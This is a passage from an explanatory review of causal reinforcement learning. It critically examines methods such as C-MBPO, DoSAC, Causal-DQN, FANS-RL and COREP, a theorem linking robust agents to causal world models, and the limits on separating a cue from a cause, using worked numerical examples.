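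In training conditions, SAC earned 18.61, MBPO 18.64 and C-MBPO 19.06. When the researchers fixed Z at 0, as if the light had broken, SAC fell to 17.64 and MBPO to 16.96, while C-MBPO earned 19.05. When they reversed the link so that Z followed −X, SAC fell to 9.61 and MBPO to 1.30.

A simple example shows why reversing Z does much more damage than holding it at 0. Suppose a controller pushes X towards zero with a force proportional to 0.4X + 0.6Z. In training, Z is close to X, so this sum is about X. With Z held at 0, the sum is 0.4X, so the push is weaker but still in the right direction. With Z equal to −X, the sum is −0.2X, so the controller pushes X away from zero. MBPO's return of 1.30 fits this pattern, because X must have spent almost the whole episode near −1 or 1, the ends of its range.

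Caron and colleagues attribute MBPO's larger loss to its learning the false link twice, in its policy and in its model of the reward, so that the simulated experience reinforced the error. This is plausible, but they didn't test the two effects separately. It is also unclear why C-MBPO's policy ignored Z. Even a correct causal model generates a Z that follows X, so a policy trained on the model's simulations could still use Z as a substitute for X.

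They prove that an agent can identify the causal links from its own experience if no hidden variable influences both a present variable and a later one, and if no effects hide a link by cancelling out exactly. The day-and-night example violates the first condition if the car can't observe the time of day. The present brightness and the traffic a moment later then have a hidden common cause, and the tests may report a link between them. The delay-aware method DECHRL makes a similar assumption. The experiment shows that the false link was harmful, but it had no hidden confounder and only two state variables, so it gives little evidence of whether such links can be found in a complex environment.

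### Hidden influences on the action

A hidden variable can also influence the actions in the data, as when doctors treat the patients who look most ill. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment, which weights each value of the confounder by its overall frequency. In the doctors' example, severe and mild cases get equal weight, so survival with treatment is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 70%, the true rate. The method works only if the data include severity.

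*Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Vo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this adjustment to SAC without observing the confounder. Its method, DoSAC, aims to learn a policy π(a | do(s)) by averaging over the previous state and action in place of the confounder. A network predicts the previous state and action from the current state, and the policy uses this prediction and the current state to choose an action.

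The adjustment requires the overall distribution of previous states and actions, but the network guesses them from the current state, so it supplies their distribution given that state. If both parts of the policy were exact, averaging over this distribution would give back the ordinary π(a | s). The same mistake in the doctors example would weight severe cases by their share among treated patients, which is 90%, and give 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 54%, the misleading figure in the original records.

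Vo and colleagues added random noise to the agents' actions during training, then tested the agents with and without it. They called this noise the confounder, so the experiments don't test confounding in the usual sense either. The table compares DoSAC with the best of six other algorithms on each task, with standard errors where available.

| Task | Best other, no noise in test | DoSAC, no noise in test | Best other, noise in test | DoSAC, noise in test |
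|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,553 ± 163 | 2,252 ± 104 | 39 ± 7 | 45 ± 6 |
| Humanoid | 1,218 ± 91 | 2,361 ± 127 | 431 ± 19 | 525 ± 20 |
| Walker2d | 3,573 ± 216 | 3,984 ± 173 | 813 ± 88 | 821 |
| LunarLander | 273 ± 2 | 282 ± 1 | 282 ± 2 | 283 ± 1 |

DoSAC did better once the noise was gone, especially on Ant and Humanoid. With the noise still present, it clearly led only on Humanoid, although Vo and colleagues claim a substantial advantage on every task.

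Another of their results undermines the causal explanation for DoSAC's advantage. They prove that DoSAC is equivalent to SAC when there is no confounder, but when they trained and tested both without noise, DoSAC scored 3,630 on Humanoid and SAC scored 2,285. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as DoSAC's different network or the extra randomness from guessing the past.

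### Planning for the worst explanation of the data

If nobody recorded the confounder, the data usually give only upper and lower limits on an action's value. In the doctors' records, half of all patients receive treatment, and 54% of them survive. If everyone were treated, overall survival could be anywhere from 27% (0.5 × 0.54), if all the patients left untreated in the records died, to 77%, if they all lived. The same reasoning gives a range of 37.5% to 87.5% if nobody were treated. The true survival rates are 70% with treatment and 55% without, but the ranges overlap, so the records alone are not enough to conclude that treatment helps.

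Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the lower limit into a version of Q-learning. Their agent learns from a demonstrator that may use information the agent lacks. When the demonstrator takes action a, the agent updates its estimate for a in the normal way. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state:

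Q(s,a) = P(a|s) × [ordinary target] + P(not a|s) × [lowest reward + γ × value of worst next state]

Causal-DQN therefore needs a demonstrator, a limited set of discrete actions and a known minimum reward. It guarantees that the true value is at least as high as the estimate, but not that the agent picks the best action. In the medical example, it would withhold treatment, because its estimate is 37.5% without treatment and 27% with it.

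The researchers tested it on 12 Atari games in which they hid part of the screen from the learner but not the demonstrator. In Pong, they hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent will overrate such shots.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing | Average over 12 games (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) |
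|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, full screen | 20.8 | 89.0 | 1.00 |
| DQN playing for itself, partial screen | −20.8 | −0.6 | 0.13 |
| DQN learning from the demonstrator | −20.8 | −9.8 | 0.10 |
| The same with a memory | −20.4 | −6.9 | 0.09 |
| Causal-DQN | 21.0 | 71.5 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN even beat its demonstrator in 7 of the 12 games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on misleading visual features that the learner couldn't see. This fits the earlier finding that Pong agents can depend on the opponent's paddle. But the researchers had examined saliency maps of the demonstrator before choosing what to hide from the learner.

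The comparison doesn't establish that confounding caused the other agents to fail. The DQN that learned from its own play also failed, even though its data wasn't confounded. Training stopped after a million steps, but Li and colleagues report that this agent usually starts to improve only after about three million.

Causal-DQN may also have succeeded partly by imitating the demonstrator. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, the lowest reward is 0, and the demonstrator picks the first action 90% of the time. Ignoring later steps, Causal-DQN estimates their values as 0.9 and 0.1, so it prefers the action the demonstrator takes more often. Copying a strong demonstrator in this way is a good strategy by itself. Comparing Causal-DQN with behavioural cloning on the same partial screens would show how much imitation contributes. The results also don't show that the agent can handle a change in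 dynamics, because the games' rules were the same in training and testing.

### Inferring what has changed

An agent can keep using a correlation that sometimes breaks if it can tell when the correlation holds. BAPR did this for regimes that its designers had described in advance. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed FANS-RL, which instead learns a description of the changes from experience.

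It assumes that hidden factors drive the changes, with separate factors for the dynamics and the reward. For a running robot, a dynamics factor might represent the wind and a reward factor the target speed. A neural network with memory infers the current factors from recent states, actions and rewards, and a second network predicts how they will develop. The system also learns which parts of the state each factor affects. The policy, a version of SAC, receives only the factors and state variables that eventually influence reward.

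Representing each factor separately makes new combinations easier to handle. If the robot has encountered four wind strengths and four target speeds, but not every pair, it can combine what it has learned about each. With a single label for the whole regime, every new pair would be unfamiliar.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the inferred reward factor tracked the target speed. The factor's values differed by 0.83 between target speeds of 0.04 and 0.48, and by 7.4 between speeds of 0.04 and 2.85. Across five episodes with target speeds close to 1.67, the values differed by at most 0.21. This is more direct evidence that the agent inferred the right quantity than a higher return would be.

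FANS-RL also achieved higher returns than the earlier methods in the paper's tests, and its lead grew as the environment changed faster. In an experiment where a robot arm had to insert a peg at a changing location, its best average return was 18.01, compared with 12.45 for the strongest alternative. When the researchers removed parts of the system, removing the factored structure hurt performance most.

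The researchers prove that the system can identify the causal links among states, actions and rewards, and which state variables are subject to change. The proof assumes that the set of possible links stays fixed and that there are no further hidden confounders. FANS-RL also assumes that sudden changes happen at set times, so it doesn't have to detect them. The proof doesn't apply when the agent learns from images, as it did in the peg experiment.

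*Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces COREP, which passes the state through two graph networks instead of modelling the changes explicitly. The networks learn how strongly different parts of the state are connected. One learns continuously. The other is meant to capture connections that stay useful across changes, so it learns only when the agent's recent prediction errors are unusual. If past errors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is two standard deviations, this network stays frozen while the recent average is between 0.3 and 0.7. The policy, a version of PPO, uses the output of both networks.

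In simulated control tasks, COREP outperformed PPO, FANS-RL's model and VariBAD, which also infers the current task from experience. It performed nearly as well as an agent that received full information about the changes. Removing the slow network or the rule for updating it lowered performance considerably.

It is less clear that COREP succeeded by tracking causes. Its training penalises one-way connections, so the learned graph can represent that two features are related but not which one influences the other. The environment also changed very irregularly in the tests. One term was a cosine wave whose frequency the researchers redrew at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.5. By step 20, the wave's angle has a standard deviation of 10 radians, more than a full turn, so the cosine's value is close to random. Much of what Zhang and colleagues call non-stationarity is therefore hard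 to distinguish from ordinary noise in a fixed environment, and the results may show robustness to noise more than adaptation.

### Adapting from recent history with fixed weights

A policy can also learn during training how to adapt later without changing its weights. Run and Ding write such a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), where θ is the fixed weights, o_t is the current observation, and C_t is the context, which is the recent and stored experience the policy can consult. In one approach, algorithm distillation, a sequence model trains on recordings of another agent's learning process. Given a new history, the model can then continue to improve in the same way.

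In the lamp example, suppose designers reverse the lamp's wiring in half of all training episodes, and each episode has ten rounds. The lamp is right half the time overall, so a policy without memory follows the sensor and earns 0.80 per round. A policy with memory can do better. After the first round, it can see whether the lamp was right and infer the wiring with 95% accuracy. In the second round, it can follow the lamp or do the opposite, and be right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91.

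But the policy with memory still depends on the lamp. If the lamp's signal becomes random, this policy will treat chance matches as evidence about the wiring and earn about 0.57 per round over ten rounds, while the policy without memory still earns 0.80. Varied training stopped the policy without memory from using the lamp, but the policy with memory learned to adjust how it uses the lamp, within the kinds of change it had seen in training.

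Old context can also mislead a policy. Suppose the wiring is normal for 100 rounds and then reverses. A policy that learned to expect fixed wiring within an episode needs about 100 reversed rounds before the evidence for the two wirings is equal. If the policy learned that the wiring has a 1% chance of switching at each round, two contradictory rounds in a row are enough to make a switch the more likely explanation. The training histories therefore need to include changes within an episode.

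### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent acts nearly optimally under a large enough class of shifts in its environment, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. The model becomes more accurate as the agent's regret decreases.

The lamp example illustrates the idea behind the proof. An observer tells the agent that the lamp will turn to noise with probability p, and gradually raises p. The best agent switches from the lamp to the sensor at p = 1/3. If the observer knows that the sensor is right 80% of the time, it can work out from the switching point that the lamp was right 95% of the time in training. An agent that may lose up to 0.01 per round could switch at any p between 0.311 and 0.356, so the observer could only work out that the lamp's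 accuracy was between about 0.935 and 0.966.

An agent's choices also show which causal direction it assumes. If someone forces the lamp to stay on, an agent that treats the lamp as an effect of the wiring will follow the sensor and earn 0.80, while one that treats it as a cause of the bit will always answer 1 and earn 0.50. The two agents behave identically in training, so we can tell them apart only after the shift.

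The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The agent must do well under interventions on any relevant variable and under mixtures of these interventions, and it must receive a description of each shift. Its action may affect the reward directly, but may not change other variables that affect the reward. This excludes most reinforcement-learning problems, in which actions lead to new states. The best action must also depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise they couldn't be inferred from the agent's choices. Even under these conditions, there are rare exceptions in which the numbers happen to coincide.

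One objection is that an agent can be reliable without a causal model. An agent that always follows the sensor earns 0.80 whatever happens to the lamp. This agent isn't robust in the theorem's sense, because it earns 0.15 less than the best policy when the lamp works. The theorem applies to agents that do almost as well as possible after every shift, but a designer may be satisfied with an agent that never does badly.

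It is also debatable whether the agent itself has learned the model, because the proof shows only that its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct one. A table listing the right policy for every possible shift would contain the same information without resembling a model. The theorem also sets a requirement that such an agent must meet without showing that training by reward produces one, and the failures of PPO and SAC suggest that ordinary training often falls short of that requirement.

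### When data cannot separate a cue from a cause

An agent can't learn a causal model from just any data. Suppose two features, X and Z, always had the same value during training. In one possible world, the agent earns a reward for matching X, and Z is only a cue. In another, it is the other way round. Both worlds produce exactly the same data, so by Bayes' rule

P(world 1 | data) / P(world 2 | data) = P(world 1) / P(world 2)

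After a million rounds, the odds are the same as before the first.

Statistical tests for causal links also fail when Z is an exact copy of X, because once either is known, the other adds nothing to the prediction of reward. C-MBPO could distinguish them in its experiment because Z contained noise, so it was not an exact copy of X.

RSC-SAC can create artificial states in which X and Z differ, but it has no real rewards for them, so its learned model has to predict the rewards. The penalty on using many inputs favours a model that uses only one of the two features, but it doesn't determine which one.

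The missing information has to come from outside the data. Someone may know that a person wired the lamp by hand, or that the door opens before the light comes on. An agent that can set Z itself can find out by experiment which world it is in, and a second training environment helps if X and Z differ there. Even a few cases where they differ can be enough in principle. If X and Z differ in 1% of rounds, 1,000 rounds will contain about ten such cases, and the rewards in all ten will fit only one of the two worlds. However, an agent trained on reward in the ordinary way may still fail to learn from so few rounds.

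An agent without any of this information can still detect when X and Z first differ, because the combination is new, even though it doesn't know which feature to follow. It could then choose an action that is safe in both worlds, or ask a person. If a mistake would do little harm, it could also follow either feature once and use the reward to learn which world it is in.
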